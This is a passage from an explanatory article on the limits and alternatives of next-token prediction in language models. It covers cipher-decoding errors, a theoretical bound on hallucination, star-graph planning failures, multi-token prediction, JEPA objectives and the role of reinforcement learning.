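| Reverse a list of words | the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | the version of the task | 42% | 23% |
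| Encode with a shift cipher | the input | 21% | 11% |

In one case, GPT-4 was given an encoded version of the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." It decoded the sentence correctly when each letter had been shifted by 13 places, but with a shift of 12 it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in online text as a shift of 12.

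Suppose a model decodes unreliably, and the coded letters favor the right sentence over a rival by only 10 to 1. If the rival is 100 times as probable as the right sentence before the letters are considered, the combined odds are 10 to 1 for the rival. A model that decoded reliably would get odds of millions to one from the letters, so the sentence's prior probability would hardly matter. The objective therefore seems to explain the direction of a model's errors better than it explains why the model makes errors at all.

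The predictions came before the tests, which makes them stronger evidence than an explanation after the fact. But the better performance on common tasks is partly due to the data, since any method that learns from examples will probably do better on tasks with more of them, whatever loss it uses.

Later models reduced these effects without removing them. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found that GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts when it answered directly, but averaged 32% when it worked through the letters in writing. OpenAI then trained o1 to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave an early version of o1 some of the same tests. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least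 probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

The difference between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared in o1, but it came back when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by having o1 sort words that all began with the letter i. When forming acronyms, o1 was almost perfect on both the common and rare versions but used far more tokens on the rare one. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that prompts that spell out a strategy helped most with uncommon shifts. It tested models of roughly o1's generation and earlier, all much weaker than those of late 2026.

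### Why likelihood favours guessing

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining pushes models towards such errors even if the training text contains none.

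Their argument compares writing with the easier job of recognising valid statements. Let $V$ be the set of valid responses and $E$ the set of plausible but false ones. A test of recognition takes half its items from real text, which is all valid here, and half at random from $E$. Any language model $q$ can take this test by accepting a response when its probability is above $1/|E|$ and rejecting it otherwise. Then

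$$\text{generation error} \;\ge\; 2\times\text{recognition error} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta ,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the share of real text that the model accepts and the share of its own output that it accepts.

In the proof, twice the recognition error equals the share of real text that the model rejects plus the fraction of $E$ that it accepts. Each accepted falsehood has a probability above $1/|E|$, so that fraction is at most the probability that the model generates an accepted falsehood. The model rejects nearly the same share of real text as of its own output, with a difference of at most $\delta$. The rejected output consists of falsehoods and valid responses, and the valid ones have a total probability of at most $|V|/|E|$. Adding these up gives the bound.

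Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. That probability is just below the threshold of $1/364$, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and its recognition error is one half. Because it accepts nothing, $\delta=0$. There are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the bound is $1-2/364$, or 99.5%. The true error rate is 364 in 365, or 99.7%.

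A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and the bound doesn't rule this out because $\delta$ is 1. All of the model's output is above the threshold, but none of the real text is, because the real text states birthdays. Training with cross-entropy tends to make $\delta$ small, a property called calibration. For example, if the responses above the threshold make up 70% of real text but have a total probability of only 60% under the model, raising all their probabilities by the same small factor lowers the loss. For the unknown birthday, spreading the probability evenly over the 365 days gives a loss of $\ln 365\approx5.9$ nats, while putting all of it on "I don't know" gives an infinite loss.

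For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the bound depends on the share that occur exactly once in the training data, which estimates how often a new fact will be one the model has never seen. If 20% of birthdays occur once, a calibrated model should get roughly 20% wrong. The full theorem subtracts a correction of $(35+6\ln N)/\sqrt N$ for $N$ examples. This is nearly 12 percentage points with a million examples and about 1.5 with a hundred million, where the guaranteed minimum error is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also give a calibrated method with an error rate close to this bound, so the bound is close to the best possible. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an earlier bound for such facts.

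The errors come from combining limited data with an objective that scores spreading probability over possible answers above abstaining. Likelihood alone doesn't cause them, because a model that matched error-free text exactly would make no errors. Predicting one token at a time isn't the cause either, because the analysis covers any model fitted to the distribution of text.

Some errors have causes other than next-token prediction. A model whose architecture limits it to the previous two words can't determine whether "completely out of" should be followed by "her mind" or "his mind". DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

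*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies a setting in which, for any countable collection of possible languages, some algorithm eventually stops making errors. This doesn't contradict the bound, because such an algorithm need not be calibrated and can produce only safe outputs.

One objection is that the bound concerns only what a model writes, not what it represents. Kalai and colleagues note earlier findings that a model's internal activations help predict whether its answers are correct, so a model may represent its own uncertainty and still guess. They attribute much of this guessing to later training. Of ten well-known benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing always had the higher expected score on those. They propose telling the model how answers will be scored, for example that a right answer earns 1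 point and a wrong one loses 9. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% confident.

### A planning task that looks trivial

A common criticism of next-token prediction, made by Yann LeCun among others, is that errors accumulate. If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 200 tokens contains at least one error 87% of the time. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) reply that this is a problem with generating text, and that the model may still have learned to predict each token very well. A program that checks the model's work and backtracks could then recover a good plan. They looked for a case where training itself fails.

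Their task uses a star-shaped graph. Suppose the arrows are 5→2→9→4 and 5→7→1→8. The model sees the individual arrows in random order, the starting point 5 and the goal 8, and has to write the path 5, 7, 1, 8. Training gives it the correct answer so far at every step, a procedure called teacher forcing:

- after 5, it must predict 7, which requires working out which arm leads to 8
- after 5 and 7, it must predict 1, which it can look up as the end of the arrow from 7
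- after 5, 7 and 1, it must predict 8, which it can look up in the same way

The look-up is easy, so the model learns it first. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. Once the model has learned the cheat, predicting the later nodes doesn't train it to plan, and only the first choice still provides a useful signal. To make that choice correctly, the model has to trace the arm back from the goal, and a single wrong step makes the answer useless. If each of five steps could use any of ten operations, only one of 100,000 combinations would work, and the nearly correct ones would do no better than the rest.

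Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers (including a pretrained GPT-2) and Mamba, a recurrent architecture, on 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the correct arm about as often as random guessing would, half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, even when it was the wrong one, which is good evidence that they had learned the cheat.

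Even small models solved the task when they were trained to write the path backwards, as 8, 1, 7, 5, because only one arrow leads into each node and so every step is a look-up. A second change to training replaced the correct earlier steps in the input with uninformative tokens, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This worked on some easier graphs, but in most cases the models couldn't even fit the training data.

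### Likelihood, factorisation or optimisation

The chain rule is exact in either direction, so writing the path forwards or backwards describes the same distribution, and the lowest possible loss is zero both ways. A model that guesses between two arms has a loss of $\ln 2\approx0.693$ nats per new graph. The planning model therefore has a higher likelihood than the cheating one, whose failure shows up as high loss on unseen data, unlike that of models that reach the same loss with worse representations.

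The order of the factorisation matters because it determines which steps are easy to learn, and so what the optimiser learns first. In the original experiment, the models could also memorise the first nodes of the training paths. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, removed that option by generating new graphs throughout training, and the standard set-up still failed. A better solution existed, but gradient descent did not find it. Cao and Vempala's guarantee for next-token prediction doesn't apply here because it assumes training finds the model with the lowest loss.

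Frydenlund also disputes how much the task shows about next-token prediction. He found several small changes that make it learnable with ordinary next-token training. One is to hide or replace some of the earlier nodes in the answer during training, much as Bowman and colleagues dropped words to keep a decoder from ignoring its latent. If 7 is hidden, the model can't use it to look up 1 and has to work back from the goal. This is a shorter version of the task it must solve for the first node, so training on the later nodes helps it learn that task again. Another change is to list the arrows of each arm in order, though still mixed with those of other arms, which works even though the cheat remains available.

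Frydenlund concludes that the claim against next-token prediction is unfounded or at least very limited. His fixes work less well as the number and length of the arms grow, which is a weakness for applying them to harder problems, but they show that the failure is fragile. Bachmann and Nagarajan had conjectured, without testing it, that the failure might extend to writing stories, where an author must decide on the backstory before describing the conflict, even though readers learn of the conflict first.

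A year later, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) found a version of the task on which next-token training succeeds. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, they used one huge fixed graph and had the model memorise the graph's arrows in its weights. They trained the model to write the paths to some of the endpoints and tested it on the others. Transformers and Mamba both found the right paths, even though the first step should have been just as hard as in the earlier version.

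The explanation lies in how the model represented the graph. It arranged the nodes' vectors so that nodes close together in the graph were close together in space, including nodes that never occurred together in training. It could then find the first step by comparing distances. A look-up table that stored each arrow separately, with unrelated vectors for the nodes, would have fit the memorised arrows equally well. The researchers argue that the usual explanations, such as a lack of room for the table or the geometry being simpler to describe, don't account for why the model learned the geometric arrangement. In a much simpler two-layer model, they traced a similar geometry to the course of training on cross-entropy. Inductive bias helps next-token prediction here, though nobody yet fully understands why.

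### Predicting more than one token

If the later nodes give away the answer, one can ask the model for them earlier. In multi-token prediction, separate output layers on a shared network predict the next $k$ tokens from the same context:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac1k\sum_{m=1}^{k}\log q_m(x_{t+m}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

In the small graph, the second output layer has to predict 1 when the model has seen only 5, so it can't use 7 to look up 1.

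Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, trained models with up to 13 billion parameters to predict several tokens at once. The largest model solved 12% more problems on one programming benchmark and 17% more on another than a comparable next-token model. The benefit grew with model size. *AdaMTP* (2026) reports that companies have since adopted the method for large-scale pretraining.

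Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, returned to star graphs. With two arms of five nodes and half a million examples, predicting two tokens ahead gave 100% accuracy, while next-token prediction stayed at 50% regardless of the amount of data. They also tried trees that branch at every node, where the cheat doesn't work. Next-token training then improved with more data, but multi-token training still did better in most settings. On a logic task of finding values that satisfy a set of conditions, training to predict seven tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5%. On an arithmetic puzzle, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

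They proved how the method helps in a very small case. In the path 5→7→8, where 8 is the goal, the second output layer must predict 8, which is in the prompt. In their model, this output layer reads directly from the network's first layer, so the first layer gets a clear signal to attend to the goal. The network's second layer can then identify 7 from the arrow that leads into 8. Under next-token training, the signal reaching the first layer depends on the second layer, which does nothing useful at the start of training.

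After training, the models write one token at a time with the first output layer alone. Nothing in the distribution of text is new to them either. A perfect next-token predictor already determines the distribution two tokens ahead, since

$$p(x_{t+2}\mid x_{\le t})=\sum_v p(v\mid x_{\le t})\,p(x_{t+2}\mid x_{\le t},v).$$

Each output layer also trains by maximum likelihood, so the change of objective seems to help mainly by making a good solution easier to reach. It also requires the hidden vector to hold information about later tokens in a form that a simple output layer can use. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) warns that models trained this way may still learn shortcuts that ignore the rules of the environment they describe.

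### The case for predicting representations

LeCun goes further and proposes to stop predicting raw data. Balestriero and LeCun (2024) argue for this in the case of images in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*. Many methods compress an image into a short code and train a network to rebuild the pixels from that code. The training minimizes squared error, which can again be a form of maximum likelihood.

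Suppose an image is described by two independent numbers, one for background brightness, with variance 9, and one for an object's outline, with variance 1. If the code can store only one, the average squared error is 1 if it keeps the brightness and 9 if it keeps the outline. The loss therefore strongly favours brightness, even though the outline identifies the object.

In photographs, the directions in pixel space that vary most can be less useful for recognising objects than those that vary least. Balestriero and LeCun kept only the highest-variance directions in a set of small photographs, which together explained 90% of the variance, and a network trained on the results recognised the objects 45% of the time. When they kept only the lowest-variance directions, which explained 20%, accuracy was 55%. Networks trained to reconstruct images learned the high-variance directions first, which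 may be why features useful for recognition take so long to appear. When the pictures had no backgrounds, the features that suited reconstruction were also much better suited to recognition.

They also found networks with the same reconstruction error, on both training and test images, whose accuracy on a ten-class task ranged from 50% to almost 90%. Because the networks had the same loss, this result fits the inductive-bias-centred account at least as well as it fits the view that the loss is at fault. Hiding parts of the image and training the network to fill them in provably helps, while adding random noise to the pixels does not. The benefit of masking depends on the dataset and the shape of the mask.

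The argument is weaker for text, because words are already fairly abstract and nothing in text dominates the loss the way background brightness does in images. Even with pixels, Image GPT learned excellent features by maximum likelihood, though this took a great deal of computation.

LeCun's alternative is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, which predicts the representation of one view of something from another view. In a simple version, an encoder $f$ minimises

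$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x')\|^2$$

over pairs of views $x$ and $x'$. On its own this has a useless solution, in which $f$ gives every input the same vector. A second term prevents such collapse, for example by requiring every coordinate to have a variance of 1 and no correlation with the others. The idea is close to the contrastive methods of 2018 to 2022, but it doesn't need negative samples.

### Next-token prediction as a JEPA with bad views

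In October 2026 LeCun and Balestriero extended the case to language. They started from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 conjecture by Huh and colleagues that models trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, converge on the same representation of the world as the models get larger.

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove a version of this for a finite world of scenes, each of which determines one photograph and one caption. One JEPA trains on pairs of photographs and another on pairs of captions, and the pairs link the same scenes in both cases. Replacing every photograph with its caption renames the inputs but leaves the training problem unchanged. If the best solution is unique up to a rotation, both models must therefore learn the same representation up to a rotation.

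A scene can have many captions, so the choice of training pairs matters. "A dog runs on the beach" and "a puppy plays by the sea" could describe the same photograph. Balestriero and LeCun call these good views, because they share only the scene. Two copies of one caption with different words hidden are bad views, because they also share the writer's wording. A model trained on bad views may use some of its dimensions for wording, and no rotation can match those dimensions to anything in a photograph.

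They then rewrite the next-token loss for a context vector $h$ and a next token $y$ as

$$-\log q(y\mid h) \;=\; \underbrace{-\,h^\top u_y}_{\text{match the continuation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log\sum_v e^{h^\top u_v}}_{\text{prevent collapse}} .$$

The first term pulls the context towards the vector of its continuation, and the second keeps all the scores from rising together. In this sense next-token prediction has the form of a JEPA whose two views are a passage and its next token. These are bad views because they come from the same document and share its author's style. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that their theorem about wording doesn't strictly cover this case and treat the conclusion as a prediction to test.

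For each of 1,024 captioned images, the test finds the ten nearest images according to DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, and the ten captions nearest to the image's caption according to a text model. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that appear in both lists, which would be about 0.01 by chance.

| Text model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA with good views | 109 million | 0.184 |
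| Next-token prediction, same texts | 109 million | 0.111 |
| JEPA with bad views, same texts | 109 million | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |

The JEPA with good views reached 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples, about the level that next-token prediction reached after 900 million. The claim that good views need 42 times fewer samples comes from this comparison. Each JEPA sample contains three texts, so the JEPA needed only 14 times fewer tokens. In a smaller experiment, next-token prediction scored 0.043 when trained on pairs of captions for the same image and 0.042 when trained on single captions, so having paired captions in the training text doesn't by itself explain the JEPA's advantage.

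The scores measure only agreement with a vision model. A score of 0.184 means fewer than two of the ten neighbours match. Unlike Qwen, the JEPA can't write programs or answer questions, and much of what a language model learns, such as grammar or arithmetic, can't be seen in photographs. Information about wording is unhelpful in this test but necessary for identifying an author or detecting sarcasm.

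The good views also require knowing which texts describe the same image. In the large experiment, a captioning model that could see the images wrote two of each image's three texts. When the researchers used the original text and a paraphrase made without the image, a smaller JEPA's score fell from 0.107 to 0.060. One of the large model's four runs used a different setting and scored 0.121, while the average of all four was 0.168. The researchers tuned the training settings only for the JEPA with good views.

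Even so, the comparison on identical texts is fairly strong evidence that the objective can change what a model represents. It also suggests that the choice of views matters more than the use of a JEPA, since the JEPA with bad views scored below next-token prediction.

### Adding to the loss instead of replacing it

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NITP*, make a less radical proposal, Next Implicit Token Prediction, which keeps next-token prediction and adds a target for the hidden vectors. They argue that many changes to a hidden vector hardly affect the probability of the next token, so the loss does little to control them. During ordinary training, they saw the vectors crowd into fewer dimensions and point in increasingly similar directions.

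Their total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \lambda\,\big(1-\cos(P(h_t),\,z_{t+1})\big),$$

where $z_{t+1}$ is the vector that one of the network's own early layers computes for the next token, $P$ is a small network, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. Early layers keep more detail about a word's meaning in its context than the last layer does. The training treats $z_{t+1}$ as fixed, so the model can't lower the loss by making the target easier.

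On a model with 9 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by 5.7 percentage points, and on two other tests by 6.4 and 4.3 points. These are large gains for about 2% more computation in training and no extra computation in use. They are compatible with Roeder and colleagues' theorem. Exactly equal probabilities would fix the vectors up to a linear map, but real training stops well short of exact equality, and a linear map can still shrink some dimensions almost to zero.

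*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, the small study that found very different representations in a prediction model and a grammar classifier, also reports on a third network trained on both objectives. This network did well on both tasks, but its second layer was more similar to the classifier's (correlation 0.54) than to the prediction model's (0.27). Adding an objective can evidently change a representation a lot, at least in a two-layer network. The researchers caution that the objectives also differed in their inputs and targets, so the study did not isolate the effect of the loss.

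They compared the networks with brain scans of 102 adults learning the same artificial language. The prediction model best matched the patterns that learners had in common, even though the adults were learning from corrections. Patterns related to the classifier better predicted which adults would do well a week later.

### What the practical record shows

By late 2026 the strongest AI models had proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. These proofs are hard to reconcile with the claim that a system built on next-token prediction can't plan. They are weaker evidence about next-token prediction alone, because developers of reasoning models add a great deal of reinforcement learning after pretraining.

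Companies don't always disclose enough to separate the effects of next-token prediction from those of reinforcement learning. When McCoy and colleagues tested o1, OpenAI had not published the exact details of its training, so they could only infer that it probably included a substantial amount of next-word prediction. DeepSeek has been more open. It used multi-token prediction in pretraining its V3 model and built its reasoning model R1 on V3, so R1's success can't be attributed to next-token prediction alone, even before considering reinforcement learning.

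Small experiments show that reinforcement learning can add abilities that next-token prediction struggles to produce. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained transformers from scratch to say whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd number of ones. Next-token prediction followed by reinforcement learning did better than next-token prediction alone, and performance improved quickly once reinforcement learning began.

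Reinforcement learning seems to change a model's predictions only slightly. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared it with fine-tuning on worked solutions. After reinforcement learning, the KL divergence from the original model was much smaller, and the words that changed most were relevant to the task. One possible explanation is that the model had already gained nearly all of its ability in pretraining.

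A model's success rate can change greatly even when its KL divergence from the original model is small per token. Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and reinforcement learning makes it write only the solutions that succeed, in the same proportions as before. The KL divergence from the original model is then $\ln 1000\approx6.9$ nats per solution. Over a solution of 5,000 tokens, this is about 0.0014 nats per token, yet the success rate has risen from 0.1% to 100%.

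Reinforcement learning still depends on the range of solutions the pretrained model can produce, since it can't reward solutions that never appear. The practical record is therefore good evidence that pretraining by likelihood can supply a workable starting point for hard mathematics. As with GPT-3, it can't show how much the loss contributed. A more informative experiment would pretrain models on the same text with different objectives, then apply the same reinforcement learning to each.
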